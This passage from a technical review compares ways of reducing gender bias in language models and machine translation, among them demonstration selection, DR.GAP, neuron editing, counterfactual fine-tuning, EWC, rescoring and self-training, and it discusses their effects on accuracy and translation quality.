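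To make a demonstration, Su and colleagues took the more positive of the two responses and swapped its gendered words to create a matching response for the other version. The prompt then contained both versions with equivalent answers. They compared the five sentences with the largest gaps, five sampled sentences and a handwritten instruction to respond without expressing bias. The numbers are average sentiment gaps on separate test sentences, so lower is better:

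| Model | No mitigation | Five largest gaps | Five sampled | Handwritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.335 | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.214 |
| ChatGPT | 0.455 | 0.325 | 0.408 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | 0.469 | 0.273 | 0.343 | 0.379 |

Both kinds of demonstration did better than the instruction in all three of these 2023 models. Choosing the demonstrations with the largest gaps worked better than sampling them for ChatGPT and GPT-4, but practically no better for Alpaca. For GPT-4, the largest-gap demonstrations reduced the gap by 42%, sampled demonstrations by 27%, and the instruction by 19%.

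This is some of the most direct evidence that a diagnostic signal can improve the choice of demonstrations, but it is not strong. The ChatGPT result for the largest gaps varied by 0.079 over three trials, about as much as its advantage over sampling, and GPT-4 had only one trial. The largest-gap demonstrations also did better in both GPT models when the prompt had fewer than five of them, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

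The paper also describes the five sampled sentences in one place as written by ChatGPT and in another as coming from the generator trained to provoke bias, like the five with the largest gaps. If ChatGPT wrote them, the comparison mixes the effect of the ranking with that of the generator. If they came from the generator, even the "random" demonstrations had been selected for bias to some extent, and the comparison may understate the value of the signal.

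Equal sentiment is also a weak standard for a good answer. For the question about pay, the response that calls the pay gap great is presumably the more positive one, so the rule would produce a demonstration that approves of underpaying both men and women. The mitigated responses also resembled each other more, and in one published example GPT-4 answered both versions identically. Identical outputs would be a bad sign in translation, as with the GE score.

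### Trying out demonstrations before using them

A developer can also put candidate demonstrations in a prompt, measure the results on development data and keep the best ones. Hu and colleagues did this with the census records. They divided the people by gender and income and used clustering to choose varied candidates from each group. They then repeatedly drew sets of candidates and scored them by

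α × gain in predictive performance + (1 − α) × gain in fairness,

with α = 0.5 and both gains measured against a prompt without demonstrations. Each person's score was the average for the sets they had been in, and people with higher scores were more likely to appear in later sets.

With eight randomly chosen women as demonstrations, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for women 73% as often as for men. With the eight highest-scoring women, this ratio rose to 89%, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. With eight high-scoring men, the ratio was 77%, also higher than with the random women. Choosing the right individuals seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right gender, although Hu and colleagues report only one result for each of these sets.

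*DR.GAP* uses a similar idea but includes just one demonstration, which explains the reasoning behind its answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find questions that the target model answers wrongly in the stereotypical way but a reference model, GPT-4, answers correctly.
2. Have the reference model write out its reasoning, check it, remove unsupported assumptions about gender and refine it over three rounds.
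3. Test the resulting demonstrations on development data and discard those that reduce accuracy.
4. Use the remaining demonstration with the lowest bias score.

If F is the target model and D is the set of demonstrations that preserve accuracy, the last step is

d* = argmin Bias(F, d), for d in D.

One question is about who issued a receipt after a mechanic fixed a housekeeper's car. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning could rely on the typical gender of mechanics. The filtered version includes only the reasoning that the pronoun refers to the person who issued the receipt after fixing the car.

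The experiments covered six models. The table shows the accuracy gap on WinoBias, in points, where lower is better:

| Model | Original | Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | Handwritten demonstration | DR.GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 26.6 | 37.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-Alpaca-7B | 7.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.8 | 30.3 | 27.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
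| GPT-3.5 | 33.5 | 26.0 | 41.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 28.6 |

DR.GAP had the smallest gap for every model in this comparison. Across four tests of pronoun resolution, it reduced bias by an average of 33% to 61%, depending on the model. General ability changed little. For example, adding the demonstration lowered Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 65.1% to 62.7% and raised Alpaca's from 32.9% to 37.5%.

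An instruction combined with step-by-step reasoning achieved most of DR.GAP's improvement in Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without requiring any measurements of the model. It reduced Llama 3's gap by 18.2 points, compared with 19.4 for DR.GAP. DR.GAP had a larger advantage on the two Qwen models, QwQ and Qwen3.

It is also unclear how much the selection rule contributed. Removing the checking, filtering or refinement of the reasoning made DR.GAP less effective, but no experiment applied the same steps to a randomly chosen demonstration. However, the benefit isn't limited to the templates used for selection. A demonstration chosen on WinoBias reduced bias by 45% on BBQ, a question-answering test, and by 18% on GAP, which uses sentences from Wikipedia.

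These tests end once the model identifies the person. A translator must then give that person the right gender, so the reasoning would need another step, as in the prompts by Sant and colleagues.

A last variant measures the model's internal response to candidate demonstrations. Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024), in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, used the same kind of census data. They added ten artificial words to Llama-2-7B and trained only the numbers representing them, to help the model predict income. Half of the training records were synthetic, with gender assigned at random regardless of income. They then ranked real records by the probability the model gave the ten words after each record, and drew four demonstrations from the top 100.

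These results are for the larger Llama-2-13B using the demonstrations. The prediction gap is the difference between men and women in the share predicted to have a high income. The recall gap is the same difference among people who actually had a high income.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Prediction gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Balanced by gender and income | 74.6% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
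| Balanced, with an instruction to be fair | 76.2% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pairs differing only in gender | 68.2% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Chosen by the model, without synthetic records | 77.5% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Chosen by the model, with synthetic records | 75.7% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Choosing demonstrations only for their usefulness to the task slightly increased both gaps. The method became fairer once the synthetic records removed the link between gender and income, so its success depended on what the signal measured. Adding an instruction to be fair to the balanced demonstrations increased both gaps. Bhaila and colleagues also show that a small open model can select demonstrations for a larger one, although both were Llama 2 models and may have shared many weaknesses.

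### Changing neurons instead of the prompt

A developer with access to the weights can use a diagnostic signal to alter the model directly. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, published in February 2026, applies integrated gradients to neurons instead of to input words. It first finds words, such as "nurturing" or "cheerleader" for gender, that make the model strongly favour one group.

The forward version of the method prompts the model to predict the gender of, for example, a sensitive person, and measures how much each neuron feeding the final layer contributes to a prediction that favors one gender. The backward version gives the model the gender and measures how much each neuron contributes to differences between the words the model predicts for men and women. Both versions set the highest-scoring neurons to a constant value.

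The comparison includes two prompt-based methods. Prefix prompting tells the model not to rely on characteristics such as gender. Self-debiasing has the model examine its first answer for bias and then answer again. On BBQ, some questions don't contain enough information and the correct answer is "unknown", while others state the answer clearly. The scores below are accuracy averaged over questions about gender, nationality and religion:

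| Method | Llama 3.1, unclear | Llama 3.1, clear | Llama 3.2, unclear | Llama 3.2, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 91.2% | 59.0% | 84.6% |
| Prefix prompting | 75.1% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 69.0% |
| Self-debiasing | 87.7% | 73.0% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| Forward attribution | 66.5% | 88.9% | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Backward attribution | 74.5% | 89.0% | 68.1% | 80.0% |

The prompts often made the models answer "unknown" even when the text contained the answer. Changing the neurons did this less often. But for Llama 3.2, prefix prompting had a slightly higher average (75.9%) than either attribution method (75.2% and 74.0%). For Llama 3.1, backward attribution had the highest average, at 81.7%.

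Neuron changes had a much clearer advantage in a version of WinoBias in which the model fills in a missing pronoun. Llama 3.2 originally chose the stereotypical pronoun 95.7% of the time. The rate was 96.2% with prefix prompting and 51.5% with backward attribution.

An even split is desirable there because the sentence gives no gender cue, but it would be a serious error in translation if the sentence said "she". A neuron that carries a stereotype might also carry information from the pronoun, and this test can't show whether the altered model still uses the pronoun. Anyone applying the method to translation would need to check minimal pair accuracy as well as prior bias. The study also didn't test demonstrations chosen for a particular model, so it doesn't show whether changing neurons works better than using such demonstrations.

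### When a prompt is the better choice

A prompt is the obvious choice for a model available only through an online service. Users can still choose demonstrations by looking for errors, swapping pronouns or trying out candidates on development sentences. They usually can't compute attribution scores, but there is only weak evidence that these scores lead to better demonstrations. Users can also delete the prompt if it makes other translations worse.

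The drawback is that every request requires more processing. Five demonstrations as long as the mechanic sentence, with translations, would add about 120 words to a request to translate a 12-word sentence. A provider can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the result, but the model must write any reasoning steps again for each sentence. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* makes a similar objection to rewriting prompts in long conversations. For a service that translates millions of sentences, changing the model may therefore be cheaper.

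Results also depend on the prompt's wording. In the experiments by Sant and colleagues, replacing "human entity" with "agent" raised accuracy by about one point, and shortening the reasoning steps raised it by another four. These differences are as large as many of the gains that researchers attribute to better examples. A model update could also change which wording works best, so it helps to rerun the same test sentences after each update.

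## What debiasing costs in translation quality

Fine-tuning can also change translations that have nothing to do with gender. In the experiments below, the loss on general text ranges from none to about six BLEU points, depending mainly on which examples are used and how long training lasts. Some of the most serious side effects barely change the BLEU score.

### Why 388 sentences can damage a translator

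Catastrophic forgetting happens because basic fine-tuning doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at other text, so parameters that matter for translating news can drift. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021) distinguishes forgetting from overfitting, where a model does very well on text exactly like the new examples but badly on slight variations.

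The handcrafted set by Saunders and Byrne carries both risks because each of its 388 sentences says that someone finished their work. A model can fit such uniform sentences within minutes. An obvious precaution is to stop early, and Saunders and Byrne stopped when BLEU on separate validation text had fallen by 5%. They also trained a version for longer, until it had more or less stopped improving on the handcrafted set:

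| Method | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7 | 60.1% | 27.8 | 49.6% |
| Gender-swapped training sentences | 42.5 | 64.0% | 27.7 | 52.8% |
| Handcrafted set, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3% | 26.7 | 68.6% |
| Handcrafted set, trained for longer | 36.5 | 85.3% | 25.3 | 72.4% |
| Handcrafted set with a penalty | 42.2 | 74.2% | 27.2 | 67.8% |
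| Rescoring with the early-stopped model | 42.7 | 74.5% | 27.8 | 64.2% |
| Rescoring with the longer-trained model | 42.5 | 81.7% | 27.7 | 68.4% |

The longer training raised German accuracy by another 7 points but cost 4.3 more points of BLEU.

The gains don't come only from learning the names of jobs. Saunders and Byrne also made a version of the set without the occupations in WinoMT, replacing those sentences with ones about a "tall man" or "tall woman". Training on this version still gave about 61% of the early-stopped model's improvement in German and 76% in Spanish, though only 36% in Hebrew.

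The gender-swapped sentences improved accuracy much less, probably because the original model's masculine default carried over into the training data. Saunders and Byrne swapped the English words and then used that model to translate the new sentences.

### A penalty and a restricted choice

The penalty in the table is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a term to the training loss L that keeps important parameters close to their original values:

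L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)².

Here θⱼ is the current value of parameter j, θⱼᴮ is its value in the original, biased model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fⱼ estimates how sharply the original model's loss curves as that parameter changes, much like the Hessian in influence functions. If Fⱼ is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, moving each by 0.2 adds 0.4λ for the first and only 0.004λ for the second. Training therefore mostly changes the parameters that can move with little harm to the original translations. With EWC, the German model lost 0.5 BLEU points instead of 1.9 and kept 77% of the accuracy gain.

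Rescoring avoids most of the loss in translation quality by using two models. The original model translates the sentence first. A program then lists the other gender forms of each word, such as "die" for "der" and "Ärztin" for "Arzt", and the fine-tuned model picks the most probable combination. Because it can choose only among these forms, it can't make the vocabulary or word order worse.

Rescoring also works on systems that outsiders can't retrain. Saunders and Byrne rescored Google Translate's 2019 output and raised its Spanish accuracy from 53.1% to 68.9%. But rescoring requires a second model and a list of gender forms in the target language, and it can't fix a translation that omits the person or uses the wrong noun.

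### Why BLEU hardly registers a corrected gender

Rescoring with the early-stopped model raised German accuracy by 14.4 points but left BLEU unchanged at 42.7. Gender corrections change only a word or two at a time, and few sentences in general text offer anything to correct. In the training data of Saunders and Byrne, only 11% to 12% of the English sentences contained a gendered word, such as "he" or "woman".

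Unchanged BLEU is therefore good evidence that ordinary translation hasn't become much worse. It doesn't show whether translations of sentences about people have improved or whether debiasing has introduced new errors in them.

*Watching the Watchers* (2024) reports that some trained metrics that estimate quality without a reference translation score correct feminine translations significantly lower than correct masculine ones. A system that starts writing "la mecánica" where it is correct could therefore get a lower score.

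### Swapping gender in the target language

Counterfactual data should work better if the new translations don't come from the biased model. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary, 2023) edits existing translations instead. This is harder than swapping English words because articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun. For example, turning "Le soldat allemand est très content" (the German soldier is very happy) into "La soldate allemande est très contente" changes four of the six words.

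The procedure starts with the system's own training corpus:

1. Select English sentences of at most 20 words with exactly one gendered pronoun, one listed occupation and no names.
2. Swap the English pronoun, using a grammatical tagger to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".
3. Parse the translation and mark the occupation. A statistical model, a Markov random field developed by Zmigrod and colleagues in 2019, then predicts which other words must change gender with it.
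4. Look up the new nouns and articles in a dictionary, and use a separate inflection model for most adjectives.
5. Repair contractions, such as Spanish "de el", which must become "del".

Naik and colleagues used at most ten sentences per occupation and kept each original alongside its counterfactual. This gave 413 sentence pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian. They also tried machine-translating the swapped sentences and got worse results, which is consistent with the weak result Saunders and Byrne got with that method.

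The comparison includes the handcrafted set and a random sample of 200 to 500 ordinary training pairs, meant to remind the model of its original task. BLEU in this table is the average over four Spanish, four French and two Italian test sets:

| Fine-tuning data | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | French accuracy | French BLEU | Italian accuracy | Italian BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 36.4 | 53.5% | 35.0 | 41.2% | 34.7 |
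| Handcrafted | 76.8% | 35.9 | 78.2% | 34.0 | 56.8% | 34.0 |
| Handcrafted and random | 75.9% | 36.3 | 72.2% | 34.6 | 55.8% | 34.9 |
| Counterfactual | 77.2% | 36.3 | 70.6% | 34.9 | 57.3% | 34.6 |
| All three | 78.8% | 36.4 | 75.1% | 34.7 | 60.2% | 34.5 |

In Spanish, the counterfactual pairs matched the handcrafted set's accuracy with almost no loss in translation quality. On the test set where the handcrafted set did the most harm, it lowered BLEU from 41.3 to 40.3, while the counterfactual pairs left BLEU at 41.3. Adding 200 random pairs to the handcrafted set also recovered most of the lost BLEU, and is simpler than using EWC or rescoring.

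For French, there was a trade-off between accuracy and translation quality. The handcrafted set gave the best accuracy, 78.2%, but lowered BLEU by about one point. Each of the other mixtures lowered BLEU by less but was at least 3 points less accurate than the handcrafted set.

### Overcorrection and a broken pronoun

With the counterfactual pairs, ΔG fell from 18.3 to −4.4 in Spanish and from 10.3 to −7.6 in French, so the models now had a higher F1 score for women than for men. This looks like overcorrection, but ΔG alone can't establish that. *GFST* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 240 WinoMT sentences with "they" affect the score. A system that follows every "he" and "she" and uses the masculine for "they" has perfect recall for both genders, but its masculine precision is only 1,826/2,066, or 88%. Its ΔG is −6.2, even though it still defaults to the masculine.

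Choubey and colleagues therefore also report the difference in recall between men and women, which leaves out the "they" sentences. One of their German systems has a ΔG of −4.4 but a recall difference of only −0.3.

The translations are better evidence that Naik and colleagues' models overcorrected. In "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", the original French model translated both people as men. After fine-tuning, it translated both as women, "la coiffeuse" and "la conductrice". Naik and colleagues saw this often in all three languages, and suspect that the models respond to any pronoun in the sentence, regardless of whom it refers to. The handcrafted sentences mention only one person, so they don't train the models to tell which of two people a pronoun refers to.

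WinoMT counts the new translation as correct because it checks only the driver. Minimal pair accuracy would also accept it if "he" produced "le conducteur". A test would have to score the hairdresser too to detect this error.

A second error occurred only in French, and only with the counterfactual pairs. The models began translating "she" as "il" (he), which the original model didn't do. The cause seems to be faulty swaps in the training data. In one example, the English became "If the client does not like the photograph, she pays nothing", but the French became "Si la cliente n'aime pas la photographie, il ne paie rien". The program had changed the client to a woman but left the French pronoun masculine. About three times as many of the selected sentences contained "he" as "she", so the faulty swaps paired "she" with "il" far more often than "he" with "elle". Spanish and Italian were largely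 unaffected because they usually omit subject pronouns.

The French model trained on the counterfactual pairs lost only 0.1 points of BLEU, and its WinoMT accuracy rose by 17.1 points, so neither score reflects this problem. Anyone who read a few dozen of the model's translations would probably notice it.

### Balanced biographies and filtered translations

Using real sentences avoids faulty gender swaps, but balancing the number of sentences about men and women doesn't remove stereotypes. For *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) collected English–Spanish sentences from Wikipedia biographies, about 27,000 about women and 47,000 about men. They discarded the extra sentences about men and fine-tuned a model that had been trained on two million sentences from the European Parliament.

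| Training | BLEU | Accuracy, all sentences | Accuracy, stereotypical | Accuracy, counter-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament only | 26.9 | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Parliament and biographies together from the start | 28.4 | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 27.5 | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and all the Parliament data | 28.7 | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

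Translation quality rose, probably because biographies add variety to parliamentary speeches. BLEU improved by 1.5 points even when the biographies were just part of the original training data. But the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences grew from 9.2 to 21.8 points. Costa-jussà and de Jorge balanced the biographies by gender overall but not within each occupation, so the set can still contain many actresses and few female engineers. They suggest gender-swapping the sentences as a next step.

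Choubey and colleagues let the model write new training data and use only the translations that pass a gender check. Their method, gender-filtered self-training, has four steps:

1. Collect English sentences that contain words for only one gender, including at least one pronoun.
2. Translate them with the original model.
3. Discard any translation with a word of the other grammatical gender, or with no word of the right one.
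4. Keep equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences, add them to the original data and train a new model.

The filter is a diagnostic signal based on the model's outputs, but it keeps the model's successes, whereas Attanasio and colleagues' method looks for its likely failures. The filter is also so strict that it rejects a correct French sentence about a woman if the sentence contains a masculine noun such as "livre" (book). Only 150,000 of 4.2 million French sentences about women passed.

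| Target language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | BLEU before | BLEU after | Human rating before | Human rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5% | 85.4% | 41.7 | 41.8 | 4.52 | 4.70 |
| French | 66.2% | 71.0% | 40.5 | 40.2 | 4.55 | 4.47 |
| Hebrew | 47.5% | 48.6% | 23.4 | 23.8 | 2.84 | 3.05 |
| Italian | 38.8% | 50.0% | 34.5 | 34.6 | 3.50 | 3.59 |
| Russian | 34.1% | 39.0% | 25.7 | 26.6 | 3.86 | 3.96 |

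Adding filtered translations raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 58.8%, while adding the same amount of unfiltered translations raised it only to 52.7%. The human ratings are the most useful quality check in any of these studies because they cover sentences in which gender matters. Two professional translators per language scored 300 WinoMT sentences on a six-point scale. Ratings improved significantly in German, Hebrew and Italian, but the differences in the other two languages were not significant. In German, BLEU on news rose by only 0.1.

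Self-training can only reinforce what a model already gets right some of the time, so it would not help with a form the model never produces, such as "la meccanica" in Llama 2. In Italian and Russian, the new models still recognised men far more reliably than women, with recall differences of 41 and 48 points.

### Losing gender that is correct

A model that becomes less sensitive to gender in general may also lose facts about gender, such as that a king is a man. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) try to remove stereotypes while keeping such facts. They edit the model's weights directly instead of choosing training examples.

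They first collect internal representations from two kinds of prompt. Some contain one of 219 occupations with a gender stereotype, as in "The salesperson laughed because". The others use 13 pairs of words whose gender is a fact, such as "king" and "queen". If X is a representation and Z is the stereotype signal, the basic method looks for the matrix P that

minimises E‖PX − X‖², subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0.

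P removes all linear correlation with the stereotype while changing the representation as little as possible. Applying P to the output of certain layers builds the change into their weights.

The dual version keeps some of the directions that P would erase. It keeps a direction if its variation with the stereotype is less than t times its variation with factual gender. For example, it would erase a direction with a stereotype-to-gender ratio of 0.2 at t = 0.05 but keep it at t = 1.

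In Llama 2 13B with t = 0.05, the edit removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in each layer, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Its effect on the model's choice between "he" and "she" in English was smaller. The influence of factual gender fell by 36%, compared with 51% when the edit did not protect it, and the influence of stereotypes fell by 51%, compared with 60%. Protection therefore preserved more of the influence of factual gender, though not all of it, but also left more of the influence of stereotypes.

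Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model based on Llama 2. They measured quality with COMET, here on a scale of 0 to 100, and chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters:

| Model | German COMET | German chrF | German ΔS | German ΔG | Czech COMET | Czech chrF | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7 | 58.1 | 30.5 | 3.7 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
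| No protection | 85.3 | 55.4 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 88.6 | 50.1 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Protection, t = 0.05 | 85.1 | 54.8 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Protection, t = 1 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 88.8 | 50.4 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Stereotyping fell in every version, but in Czech the edits widened the gap between men and women (ΔG) from 2.1 to as much as 17.7. This would be expected if the edits had removed information the model needs to use feminine forms. Protecting factual gender reduced the gap, which supports the basic idea. In German, though, the stronger protection pushed ΔG to −10.1, further from zero than the original score. The edits also lowered chrF by 2.7 to 3.9 points, and protecting factual gender did little to prevent that loss.

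### Sentences without a gender cue

The fine-tuning studies above aim to improve translations of sentences with a gender cue. Without one, we might expect a fair system to produce both genders across many sampled translations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) tested this on OPUS-MT before and after debiasing. The debiasing method removes gender associations from the model's representations of occupations, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning or prompting.

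They drew 128 translations of each sentence and calculated an entropy H, which is higher when the translations differ more in meaning. They then compared sentences with "he" or "she" to the same sentences with "they":

ΔH = (H with a cue − H without a cue) / average of the two.

A good model should be less certain when the gender is open, so ΔH should be negative.

| Target language | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, debiased | ΔH, original | ΔH, debiased |
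|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.0% | 68.1% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| French | 64.3% | 64.8% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ukrainian | 45.3% | 46.1% | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Russian | 48.6% | 48.4% | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The two languages with the best accuracy had the wrong sign both before and after debiasing. Russian had the right sign only before debiasing. COMET scores changed by at most 0.04 points in any language, so a quality check would have found nothing unusual. But this debiasing also barely improved accuracy, so it is a weak test of what a more effective method would do. The entropy also reflects differences in wording that are unrelated to gender.

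Gender counts for a single example are easier to interpret. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair", the original models made the mechanic a man in every translation, in all four languages. Debiasing changed nothing in Spanish, French or Russian, but in Ukrainian it replaced the masculine default with a feminine one, making the mechanic a woman in all 128 translations. It also corrected the Ukrainian errors in the version of the sentence with "she", where the number of feminine translations rose from 72 to 128.

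### The approaches side by side

All the results in this table are for English to Spanish, with accuracy measured on WinoMT:

| Approach | Data needed | Model access | Gender accuracy | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen by low attribution (Attanasio and colleagues) | Four human translations and a pool of sentences with attribution scores | Weights, to compute the scores | 65.1% to 72.2% (68.9% with random demonstrations) | Not measured with demonstrations |
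| Counterfactual fine-tuning (Naik and colleagues) | 413 sentence pairs made from the training corpus, plus grammar tools | Weights and training data | 55.8% to 77.2% | Average BLEU 36.4 to 36.3 |
| Prompt with reasoning (Sant and colleagues) | Five invented examples with translations and short reasoning | Prompt only | 53.3% to 65.0% | BLEU down 0.2 to 1.1, COMET down 0.015 to 0.018 |

Counterfactual fine-tuning has the largest gain and almost no measured loss, but the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The first row uses Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, the second a conventional translation system and the third Llama-2-7B-chat. Flan-T5 started about 10 points ahead of the other two, so it had fewer errors to correct. The quality scores come from different texts, and the accuracy figures don't cover the second person mentioned in each sentence or sentences without a cue.

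No published study appears to have compared all three approaches on the same model. Saunders and Byrne came closest, testing handcrafted and gender-swapped sentences on the same systems. They couldn't have included few-shot prompting, which generally doesn't work with conventional translation systems like theirs. None of the studies discussed here used pronoun attribution to choose sentences for fine-tuning, so the effect of doing that on translation quality is unknown.
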